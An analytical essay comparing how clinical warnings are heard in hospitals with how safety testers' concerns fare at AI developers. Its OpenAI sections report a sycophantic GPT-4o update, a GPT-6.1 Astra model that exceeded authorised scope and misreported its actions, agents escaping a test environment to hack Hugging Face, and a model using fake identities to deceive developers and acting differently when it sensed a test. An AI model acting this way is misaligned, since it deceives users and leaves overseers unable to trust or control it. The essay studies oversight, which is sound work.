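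Ten emergencies are too few to settle anything, and Haegdorens and colleagues were testing a scale they had developed themselves. The studies in Belgium and at the Mayo Clinic also share a weakness, because a worried nurse's call for help can lead to a transfer, which then counts as a correct prediction. Still, the figures are good enough that a normal score is a poor reason to dismiss a worried nurse. Under the existing guideline for the National Early Warning Score, clinical concern should override the score.

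A worry that no measurement supports often never reaches the other profession. *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) followed three Dutch surgical wards for a year. Nurses found normal vital signs on 18,727 occasions and recorded worry on 605 of them, but called the doctor only 62 times, about one worry in ten. More than half of those calls led to a necessary intervention. Nurses may have dealt with some of the other 543 worries themselves, and others probably needed no action, but nobody knows how many of those patients needed a doctor.

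Nurses at the Mayo Clinic, by contrast, called a clinician (usually a resident, a physician assistant or a nurse practitioner) at least 93% of the time when their worry rose to 2 or more during a shift. The clinician came to the bedside in 29% of cases when the nurse's worry was 2, and in 43% when it was 4. Some clinicians who didn't come may have given good advice by phone. But if the Dutch wards had a problem, it was mainly at the third of the six steps, speaking up, while at the Mayo Clinic it was more likely at the fourth or fifth, hearing the concern and deciding what to do.

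Letting nurses call a rapid response team on worry alone does not seem to produce too many trivial calls. Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, examined 4,634 calls at a private hospital in São Paulo. Of the patients whose nurses had called only because they were worried, 40% went to intensive care, compared with 50% of those with abnormal vital signs and no recorded worry. Gentil and colleagues suggest that worried nurses call earlier and so prevent some transfers. But these patients may also have been less ill to begin with, and records of past calls can't show which explanation is right.

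A safety tester with a bad feeling about a model is in a similar position to the nurse, but nobody has scored testers' worries from 0 to 4 and checked what happened next. Until someone does, a product manager has no figures to help decide how seriously to take those worries.

### Friends and go-betweens

A nurse who has no convincing number to report can still rely on her relationships with doctors. Nurses in Perth told Jones and colleagues that a good working relationship with a senior doctor made the doctor listen, and one said it gave her "a little bit of power". Another recalled a doctor who calmed down on the phone once he realised who was calling.

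The nurses put much of their effort into maintaining these relationships. They usually began with a polite, tentative approach, which the doctor sometimes didn't recognize as a request for help, much like the missed hints in the simulated obstetric emergencies. One nurse was worried about a patient's low blood pressure before surgery. When being nice didn't work, she deliberately became blunt, and the doctor responded well. Jones and colleagues point out that doctors are used to explaining their clinical reasoning aloud and nurses are not. They propose that nurses state what they think is wrong, why, and what they want done, but they have not yet tested whether this works.

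Relying on relationships has drawbacks. A new or temporary nurse has no favours to call in, and a warning shouldn't depend on who is on duty. Friendship may also make people more reluctant to bother each other. Some of the nurses apologised to doctors for calls that the chart required, and one doctor said such calls felt like a "box checking exercise". Doctors who are often called about slightly low readings in healthy young patients learn to pay less attention, so the number on the chart also becomes somewhat less persuasive. Jones and colleagues studied only one hospital, and the interviewer worked there, which may have made nurses either franker or more careful.

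Another solution is to have someone whose job involves working with both professions. Hospital pharmacists do this when they check what doctors prescribe and advise the nurses who give the drugs. *The role of organizational and professional cultures in medication safety* (Machen, Jani and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 42 articles on how professions deal with medication errors. A study from Thailand mapped who consulted whom and found pharmacists near the centre, acting as "bridges" between doctors and nurses.

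An American study in the same review is less encouraging. Pharmacists were an important "stop-gap" who caught and corrected doctors' errors before they reached the patient, but the researchers found no case in which a pharmacist had told the doctor about the mistake. This made each patient safer but gave the doctor no reason to prescribe differently. A safety engineer attached to a product team could easily fall into the same habit, patching each bad behaviour without telling the people who train the next model. Go-betweens therefore need to report mistakes as well as fix them, which can mean telling a more powerful colleague that he was wrong.

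Machen and colleagues also cite research in which nurses and pharmacists said they would report any medication error, while doctors were more likely to report one if the patient had got worse. Nurses and pharmacists treat even a harmless error as evidence that something is wrong. Doctors also tended to leave reporting to nurses. A hospital's error reports will therefore capture more of the mistakes nurses and pharmacists notice than of those only a doctor would recognise. Machen and colleagues did not grade the quality of the articles, and the findings about bridges and stop-gaps come from one study each, so those findings are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens.

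### The Bristol heart surgery case

Between 1984 and 1995, surgeons at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England performed complex heart operations on children, and too many of them died. A public inquiry chaired by Professor Ian Kennedy published its findings in *Learning from Bristol* (2001). According to the *BMJ*'s *Bristol inquiry condemns hospital's “club culture”* (2001), the inquiry concluded that 30 to 35 children who died between 1991 and 1995 would probably have survived elsewhere. Mortality among babies under one was probably double the rate for England.

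The warning came from Stephen Bolsin, who joined the hospital as a consultant anaesthetist in September 1988. He told the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry that he soon became concerned about how long the operations took and how long children spent on bypass, with a machine doing the work of the heart and lungs. He was comparing Bristol with what he had seen at the Brompton Hospital in London. A colleague who relied on the unit's own annual report for 1987 would have seen little sign of a problem. Bolsin had taken the first two of the six steps by noticing something and seeing it as a danger.

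In August 1990 Bolsin, an anaesthetist, wrote to John Roylance, the hospital's chief executive, to raise doubts about surgery. As a consultant, Bolsin was formally the surgeons' equal, but his warning had to cross two boundaries, one between anaesthesia and surgery and the other between doctors and managers.

It's still unclear what happened to the letter. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry recorded that Roylance telephoned Bolsin about it. Bolsin said he also met James Wisheart, the senior heart surgeon, at Wisheart's request, but Wisheart denied this. A Dr Williams said he had spoken to Wisheart about the letter, but Wisheart did not recall the conversation. In the same months, Miss Hawkins, a health service manager, heard from colleagues elsewhere in the region who were unhappy with the Bristol service. Some wanted to move their contracts. She passed this on to the Department of Health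 in December 1990. Her complaint and Bolsin's came from different professions and took different routes.

Wisheart could have asked outside surgeons to review the results, and Roylance could have insisted on a review. According to BBC News, the inquiry criticised Roylance for inaction, for relying too heavily on Wisheart, and for not acting on the 1990 letter, but allowed that Bolsin might not have expressed his concerns "sufficiently clearly or strongly". If Roylance did not grasp how serious the letter was, the warning failed at the fourth step, where someone with power hears it. If he did, it failed at the fifth, where someone decides.

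Jurisdiction helps to explain why a manager might do so little. Roylance could reasonably think that surgeons were the right people to judge surgery, but in Bristol that meant relying on a surgeon whose own results were in question. Roylance was a radiologist and knew less about operating on babies' hearts than Bolsin, who had no authority to act. An independent surgeon could have given Roylance, who did have that authority, the surgical expertise that neither man fully had.

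Bolsin went on raising his concerns, including with the Department of Health and the medical royal colleges, according to *The Bristol Inquiry*, an online encyclopaedia article. In 1995 a child, Joshua Loveday, died during a complex operation by another of the surgeons, Janardan Dhasmana, after clinicians had met to discuss the case. Joshua's case is closer to an override, because by then the doubts had reached people who could stop the operation. His parents did not know about the meeting, and the inquiry found that Dhasmana should have told them and asked whether they still wanted the surgery.

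Another encyclopaedia article, *Bristol heart scandal*, records that the medical regulator later struck off Wisheart and Roylance and barred Dhasmana from operating on children for three years. So the sixth step, real change, came only after years of further operations.

Bolsin did speak up, and a course in speaking up would probably have done little for him except, perhaps, make his letter blunter. In 1990 Roylance had a letter from one anaesthetist about a branch of medicine that neither of them practised. It's easier to judge him harshly now that everyone knows how many children died. The letter was a poor basis for closing a unit, but it was a good reason to ask an outside surgeon to look at the figures.

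## Which professional groups hold power inside AI developers?

In Bristol, it was at least clear that John Roylance, as chief executive, could have ordered a review of the heart operations. AI developers have chief executives too, but below them it's much harder to tell who can overrule whom. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of advanced AI, sets out a strict test of power, which is whether someone inside the company can stop a system rather than just recommend stopping it or request a delay. This is a good test for a single launch, but it leaves out people who can't stop anything themselves and whom executives badly want to keep. Some AI researchers now seem to be in that position.

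Most of the research on power inside AI developers is about large technology companies that put AI into their products, and very little is about leading labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The interviewees are mainly ethics workers, who look for problems such as racial bias or misinformation in their company's AI. Their job resembles that of safety staff at a leading lab, so their experience is a reasonable guide to what a safety tester might face, but not direct evidence of it.

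### Launch dates and product managers

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, webinars and other events. The smallest company in the study had about 6,000 employees, so it did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which were smaller at the time.

The ethics workers mostly found their colleagues friendly. Product teams said they would be happy to help, but then often said they had no time before the launch. Product managers controlled their teams' time, and ethics workers sometimes had to ask them for money from project budgets to fix a faulty dataset. Senior leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Many teams consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when a major change could have delayed the launch.

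Companies also rewarded people for improving numbers such as revenue or monthly users. One interviewee had been an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. To justify slowing the product down, his team had to show that the company would lose more money if it didn't. He never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company carried on as before. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Like the nurses in Perth, ethics workers relied on personal relationships to be heard, and each reorganisation could break those relationships.

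Few companies had a formal process for handling objections, so people who objected bore the risk themselves. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to tell teams to pull a product and saw no protection for himself if he did. Ali and colleagues found that people from marginalised backgrounds often felt this pressure more strongly.

These accounts come mostly from one side, and more than 100 of the people the researchers contacted did not take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The little evidence from the other side is not reassuring. A director who managed automated products said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because his company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Of six product managers at big technology firms who answered an informal enquiry,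 only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 ethics workers at eight business software and social media companies in 2023. They found that ethics staff had a fair amount of control over measuring harm but much less over fixing it. One team got its fairness measure built into the company's A/B testing system, so that engineers would see it, but could not make anyone act on the result. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, a scientist who joined the work on a major launch three months before release summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." These concerns reached the fifth of the six steps, where someone decides, and often failed there.

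Several of the ethics workers accepted this arrangement, seeing their job as providing information. They thought product managers should make the final decision, since someone also had to weigh cost and usefulness. The obstetric residents who reported an abnormal heart rate and left the decision to their supervisor saw their job in much the same way.

Lawyers had more success. According to one interviewee, if a single lawyer said that regulation required a change, that overrode any amount of disagreement from executives. Public crises also gave ethics staff more say for a while. But lawyers can insist only on what the law requires. A product manager on an ethics team said that fairness work was virtually impossible to get done when it clearly hurt the product and there was no legal risk. Some teams also had to drop work on explaining AI decisions to users because compliance took up their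 time.

### Who feels free to criticise

Power also affects what people say in meetings. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) had 16people, in three company teams and one group of activists, play a card game about what could go wrong with AI. They then interviewed 15 of them separately and asked how the game compared with ordinary discussions at work.

Several players said they would not raise some subjects, such as the exploitation of workers, with managers present. One woman had heard that she was "too negative" and had begun to save her disagreements for the issues she cared about most. She had no engineering background and said she doubted herself when an engineer seemed wrong: "he's been here 20 years, maybe I'm wrong". Her doubt could come from his profession, his seniority or both, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which.

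Teams also dismissed concerns, such as AI's effect on the climate, as out of "scope", meaning that they might be true but were not the team's business. But a sufficiently serious problem could become a "product question" instead of an ethical one. Abbott's account of diagnosis would suggest that the ethics workers who noticed the problem may then lose their claim to decide what happens next.

One team that played the game with its manager said it could speak freely, so a boss's presence doesn't always silence people. But Widder and colleagues had trouble finding teams willing to take part, and those that agreed may have been unusually open.

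### What has changed since

More recent research suggests that ethics work has become a proper job without gaining much authority. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. In the early studies, fairness testing often depended on a motivated individual who had noticed a problem by chance. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated roles, routine tests and review boards, and some staff now have documentation among their performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

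This partly revises the picture from 2023, when ethics workers had to persuade people one at a time. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that this work gets less organisational support than building and releasing AI. The number of studies doesn't show how bad the problem is, and many of them rely on similar evidence. Interviews were the main method in 106, while only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show who feels powerless, but not how often a safety or ethics worker wins a dispute with a product manager. Deng and colleagues also have an interest of their own, since five of the nine work at Microsoft.

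### How much do the groups disagree?

If everyone in a company believed the same things, it would matter less which group was in charge. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed 111 AI experts about catastrophic risks from AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these average results:

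| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The groups differ a lot over how large and how controllable the danger is, but all tend to think researchers should consider it. Industry staff were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. So an engineer who dismisses a tester's warning may think this particular danger is small or easy to fix, rather than object to safety work in general.

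These averages are shaky. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. About 9% of respondents, or roughly ten people at most, were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme. About 16% of respondents worked in industry, though not necessarily at a leading lab. AI has also advanced a great deal since the survey, and some respondents have probably changed their minds.

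*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Respondents rated four risks, including the loss of human skills, biased decisions and human extinction. Technical researchers, governance researchers and those who study AI's effects on people largely agreed about how serious each risk was, but governance researchers thought the risks were more imminent.

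They differed more over what counts as good evidence. Researchers who study AI's effects on people clearly preferred studies with human participants to methods such as automated tests. Technical researchers' preference was weaker, and they collaborated with other disciplines the least. One suspected that evidence from interviews and descriptions might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Another, who worked in industry, complained about the "obsession with a single metric" and called such scores arbitrary. About 71% of the sample worked in universities, so the survey provides little evidence about any company. Still, two colleagues could agree that a chatbot would do serious harm by encouraging delusions but disagree about whether ten disturbing conversations prove that it does.

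Few studies include staff at the leading labs. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than lab researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. Working on the most advanced models therefore doesn't seem to make people dismiss dramatic outcomes, though people who already expected such outcomes may have been keener to join a lab.

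Field and colleagues interviewed 11 current and former lab staff, all of them research scientists, so they couldn't compare researchers with product managers or lawyers. They asked mainly about beliefs and forecasts. But one interviewee, a startup founder, described a conflict, saying that many researchers think mainly about superintelligence while the labs have to raise another $20 billion every year.

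### The rise of product culture at OpenAI

OpenAI's history shows how that pressure can change which group matters most. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

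OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit full of machine-learning experts. In 2020 its technology powered Replika, an app that let people create chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how OpenAI's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued about the app in memos and on Slack, some saying it was risky and others that adults should be able to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, though Krueger's tests may not have decided the matter. In 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

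ChatGPT became a huge success after its release in late 2022, and OpenAI hired thousands of people, many of them from technology giants that try to keep users on a screen. Nick Turley, who had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, had joined in the summer of 2022 to help develop commercial products. In early 2023 OpenAI paid an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. "This was controversial at the time," Turley said. Researchers had judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people, and he recalled them asking why it would matter if anyone used the product.

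By April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure, and that month OpenAI released an update despite doubts from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. In October, Turley, by then head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to four employees, he wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also decided to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, reversing its policy from the Replika years.

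OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and argues that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful, which is often true. But its own study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. So the users who most improve a product manager's figures are also, on average, the ones safety researchers have most reason to worry about. The study doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

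Safety staff still had some influence. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions, and outside psychiatrists found it better than its predecessor at detecting mental health problems. By then OpenAI had faced months of bad publicity over its flattering chatbot. This fits Ahlawat and colleagues' finding that a crisis gives ethics staff more power than usual.

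### Researchers who are hard to replace

By 2026, some researchers had gained influence without controlling a product or a launch date. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that a small number of elite researchers were challenging executives at OpenAI and other leading companies. The companies need them to build better models, and very few people can do the work. In 2025, competition for top researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Axios that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such researchers.

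In the clearest example, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

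OpenAI gives a different explanation. A spokesperson said the company welcomes internal debate but bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. Other sources told Curi that executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI and to growing scrutiny of safety incidents. All of these causes could have contributed, and employees who campaigned for a change have some reason to overrate their part in it. OpenAI's tolerance also has limits, since it had just fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

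### Profession, scarcity or closeness to training

Profession alone doesn't explain who has power. Product managers made the final decisions at the companies in the interview studies, but at OpenAI in early 2023 they still had to explain why usage mattered. They gained influence there as ChatGPT became a business, and the employees who did well were those responsible for the numbers the business needed.

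Closeness to model training doesn't explain who holds power very well either. The team that doubted the April 2025 update worked directly on how ChatGPT behaved, and OpenAI released the update anyway. A lawyer may know much less about a model and still be able to block a feature. Elite researchers are close to training and hard to replace, so their influence doesn't show which matters more. A better test would compare them with equally scarce people who work on something else, or with ordinary engineers on the same training runs, but none of these studies made either comparison. Scarcity seems the more likely explanation, because an executive has little reason to fear the resignation of someone easy to replace.

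Researchers' power also depends on the type of decision. In Curi's account, researchers influenced company decisions about regulation, political money and deals with government, but she gives no example of them stopping a release. A company makes many launch decisions, often quickly, and even a star researcher can't credibly threaten to leave over each one. Elite researchers may therefore have a lot of say over the company's position on a bill while a product manager decides what to release. A junior safety tester benefits from the researchers' power only if one of them takes up the tester's concern.

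Researchers who hold power because they are scarce may not keep it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, plans to build automated researchers, according to Field and colleagues. If these systems work well, OpenAI will need its human researchers less and may also have less reason to listen when they object.

Ranks are much more stable in hospitals than at AI developers. A surgeon is still a surgeon after a reorganisation, the law determines who can prescribe a drug, and a new nurse can learn within days whose orders count. Widder and colleagues point out that medicine also has professional norms, legal accountability and duties to patients that AI companies lack. Hospital ranks can keep people silent, but they also make it clear whom a worried nurse should call. A tester at an AI developer may have to work out who actually makes decisions, and the answer could change within a year.

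Professional ranks are looser in AI companies than in hospitals, and this can be an advantage because it makes them easier to change. A hospital could not make its nurses the equals of its surgeons by sending out a memo, but an AI company could give its safety testers a veto within a week, and withdraw it just as quickly. One ethics worker whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said that such teams depend on the whims of people in power, and that their work "really can be wiped out overnight".

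## Why did OpenAI release one model its testers doubted and hold back another?

In April 2025 the OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had doubts about an update but couldn't veto it, and the company released it. In September 2026 the company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, about which its researchers had concerns. OpenAI may have learned from the earlier release, but several other things had also changed in those seventeen months.

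### How the April 2025 update went wrong

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. Its April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A week after the release, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they had probably made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

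A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the user ratings count for a tenth of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If they count for four tenths, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training then makes flattery more likely even if nobody wants a flattering model.

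Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers from a version called HH, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to come back to it daily. Then the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did its "vibe check". A member of the team said HH felt off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

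In OpenAI's slightly different account, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off. Yet three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the testers used the word on Slack but left it out of their formal feedback. The choice of word matters because an executive can easily dismiss a complaint about tone, whereas a complaint about sycophancy would have described behavior that OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged.

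OpenAI finished rolling out HH on Friday 25 April. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. Users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, about opening a café that served soggy cereal and got a reply that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about a day.

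That version, called GG, was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman wrote had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, so withdrawing HH dealt with only part of the problem. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was public for only a few days, so most of these people were probably talking to other versions, and the cases do not prove that ChatGPT caused the crises.

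### Why good figures beat a bad feeling

Each group had evidence that met its own standards. Engineers had test scores, product staff had the A/B test, and Model Behavior had its conversations with the model and its members' experience of how ChatGPT should sound. Safety staff had evaluations that could block a launch, but these mostly concerned malicious users and were poorly suited to catching flattery of ordinary ones.

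None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Sycophancy could be measured, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The testers' objection was subjective partly because OpenAI had not finished building the test that might have supported it.

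OpenAI's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it responds, didn't help much either. Earlier that month, the company had downgraded the risk of persuasion in the framework. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, told Fortune (2025) that this ignored the danger to individuals such as children. Flattery isn't quite the same as persuasion, so even the old framework might not have caught HH. But Radsch's point applies to both, because a framework for large catastrophes can miss harm to individuals.

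The A/B test was also a poor check on this worry, because a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and in the trial it looked at those ratings again, along with users' preferences and how much they used the product.

OpenAI asked itself whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Under that framing, the testers had to prove their case to stop the launch. OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial had liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call". Nick Turley was overseeing the update, but neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries say who made the final decision.

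Whoever decided to launch the GPT-4o update had some reason to discount the testers' unease. People who know a product well often dislike changes to it, and a company that stopped whenever an expert felt uneasy would rarely change anything. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic could check how often nurses' worry was justified, but OpenAI has published no such record for its testers. It had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, too few to reliably estimate how often testers' doubts were right. Still, instead of launching immediately or cancelling, OpenAI could have waited a week and asked its Model Behavior team to collect the twenty worst conversations, which would have given the decision-maker more concrete evidence than the testers' unease.

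Before the launch, OpenAI discounted the impression of a few testers, who turned out to be right. It acted on much the same impression within days of the launch, once large numbers of customers were expressing it in public.

### What OpenAI promised to change

On 2 May 2025 OpenAI published a list of changes:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and would block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality. It would do so on the strength of qualitative signals or indirect measurements, even if the A/B test looked good.
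- It would give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing in the final decision.
- It would improve its automated evaluations and A/B tests, and add tests for sycophancy.
- It would measure more carefully whether models followed its published rules for their behaviour.
- In some cases it would let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch.
- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

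The promise to block launches on qualitative signals addresses the April failure most directly, because it would let a tester's impression count against good metrics. But it leaves open who decides whether to stop a launch. OpenAI did not give Model Behavior a veto or say how many uneasy testers would be enough. An executive who wanted to launch could consider the testers' doubts, as the new process requires, and still find them unconvincing.

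### GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it that day. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said OpenAI had chosen not to release the model, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, called it a delay. Both are partly right, since according to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), OpenAI dropped this version but planned to build later ones on the same base model while it worked on the failings.

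GPT-6.1 Astra was an agent meant for long tasks with little human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its own actions. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model showed levels of deception that OpenAI considered high and was willing to go beyond a request without checking back.

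These two failings are worse together. If an agent exceeds its instructions, the user can undo the damage and tighten the permissions when the agent reports this honestly, but may never find out when it misreports what it did. The invented coding agent that failed at a task and then switched off its log posed a similar problem.

NPR attributes the security concerns to OpenAI's researchers but doesn't say which of them spoke up or whom they told. Whether product staff argued for a release is also unknown. Jain explained the decision in public, which suggests that her safety staff had a large part in it, but not that she made it. Jackson describes it as a seemingly unilateral decision by the company, with no regulator involved. The April 2025 case is much better documented because OpenAI published a long post-mortem and employees talked to reporters.

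Everything public about the test results comes from OpenAI, which had some reason to want to look careful. Jackson expected some people to call the cancellation a publicity stunt to make the model sound powerful, but was not persuaded. A stunt is possible, but it would have been rather expensive. Investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and OpenAI lost a product just before its annual developer conference. OpenAI also made its statement only after the Journal's report.

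### The two decisions, step by step

The six steps from a worry to a change show where the cases differ:

| Step | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Testers find that the model feels off | Two evaluations give worse results than for the previous model |
| Someone sees a danger | Some testers see a problem of tone, others sycophancy | Researchers see deception and unauthorised action |
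| Someone speaks | Testers give feedback and discuss it on Slack | Researchers voice concerns |
| Someone with power hears | Decision-makers know of the doubts, but perhaps not of the danger | Decision-makers evidently accept the findings |
| Someone decides | OpenAI releases the update | OpenAI cancels the release |
| Something changes | OpenAI withdraws the update after complaints and promises new rules | OpenAI keeps the base model and works on its failings |

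People spoke up in both cases, so a lack of courage doesn't explain the difference. The April release was an override only if the decision-makers understood the concern. By OpenAI's account, they heard that the model felt slightly off, but not that it might encourage a delusional user. If so, the warning partly failed at the second step, where someone works out what the danger is, and at the fourth, where someone with power understands it. If the decision-makers knew about the discussion of sycophancy that three employees described, the release looks much more like an override.

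### What could explain the difference?

OpenAI's rules had changed by September 2026. It had promised in 2025 to treat deception as grounds for blocking a launch, and deception was one of the reasons it gave for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also described an evaluation of alignment (whether a model does what its developers and users intend) that could block a model even from internal use. These rules make it more believable that bad results could stop a release, but they don't prove that a rule stopped this one, since executives can also cancel a launch when no rule requires it.

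The researchers in 2026 also had a way to measure the problem. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source platform, the company built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its intended scope. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Jain may have been referring to a different test of scope when she discussed GPT-6.1, but by then researchers could at least say that a new model was worse than the last one, whereas in April 2025 Model Behavior could only say that HH was worse than it should be.

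Even if HH had failed a sycophancy test in April 2025, OpenAI might have recorded the result and launched the model anyway, as it could with bad results on its deception tests. By September 2026 it had both better measurements and rules that gave them more weight, so nobody can tell from these two cases whether the measurements or the rules mattered more.

Good test scores can also be falsely reassuring. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model with the 0% score, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Jackson, it created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in the real world. The institute ran a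 different test, and its findings don't strictly contradict the 0% score. But a company that stops launches only when its own tests look bad will miss problems those tests don't measure, which is how HH came to be released.

GPT-6.1 Astra may simply have been more dangerous. An agent can delete files, enter other people's systems and hide what it did, while a flattering chatbot harms people through what they come to believe. OpenAI also had recent experience of the harm agents can do. The attack on Hugging Face had led it to pause much of its model development for two weeks, Seetharaman reported for Reuters, and it had slowed work on the original Astra in August over its cyber capabilities. The decision-makers in April 2025 may hardly have thought of flattery as a risk at all, so it's less clear that they judged it to be a small one. OpenAI admitted afterwards that it had not focused on how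 many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

Outside pressure had also grown. The week before the cancellation, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation, and it paused the training of its most advanced models. Altman was calling for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Another scandal over an agent exceeding its instructions would have come at a terrible time. Yet OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Pressure may have made OpenAI more cautious, but it doesn't explain why the company cancelled this model and released those two.

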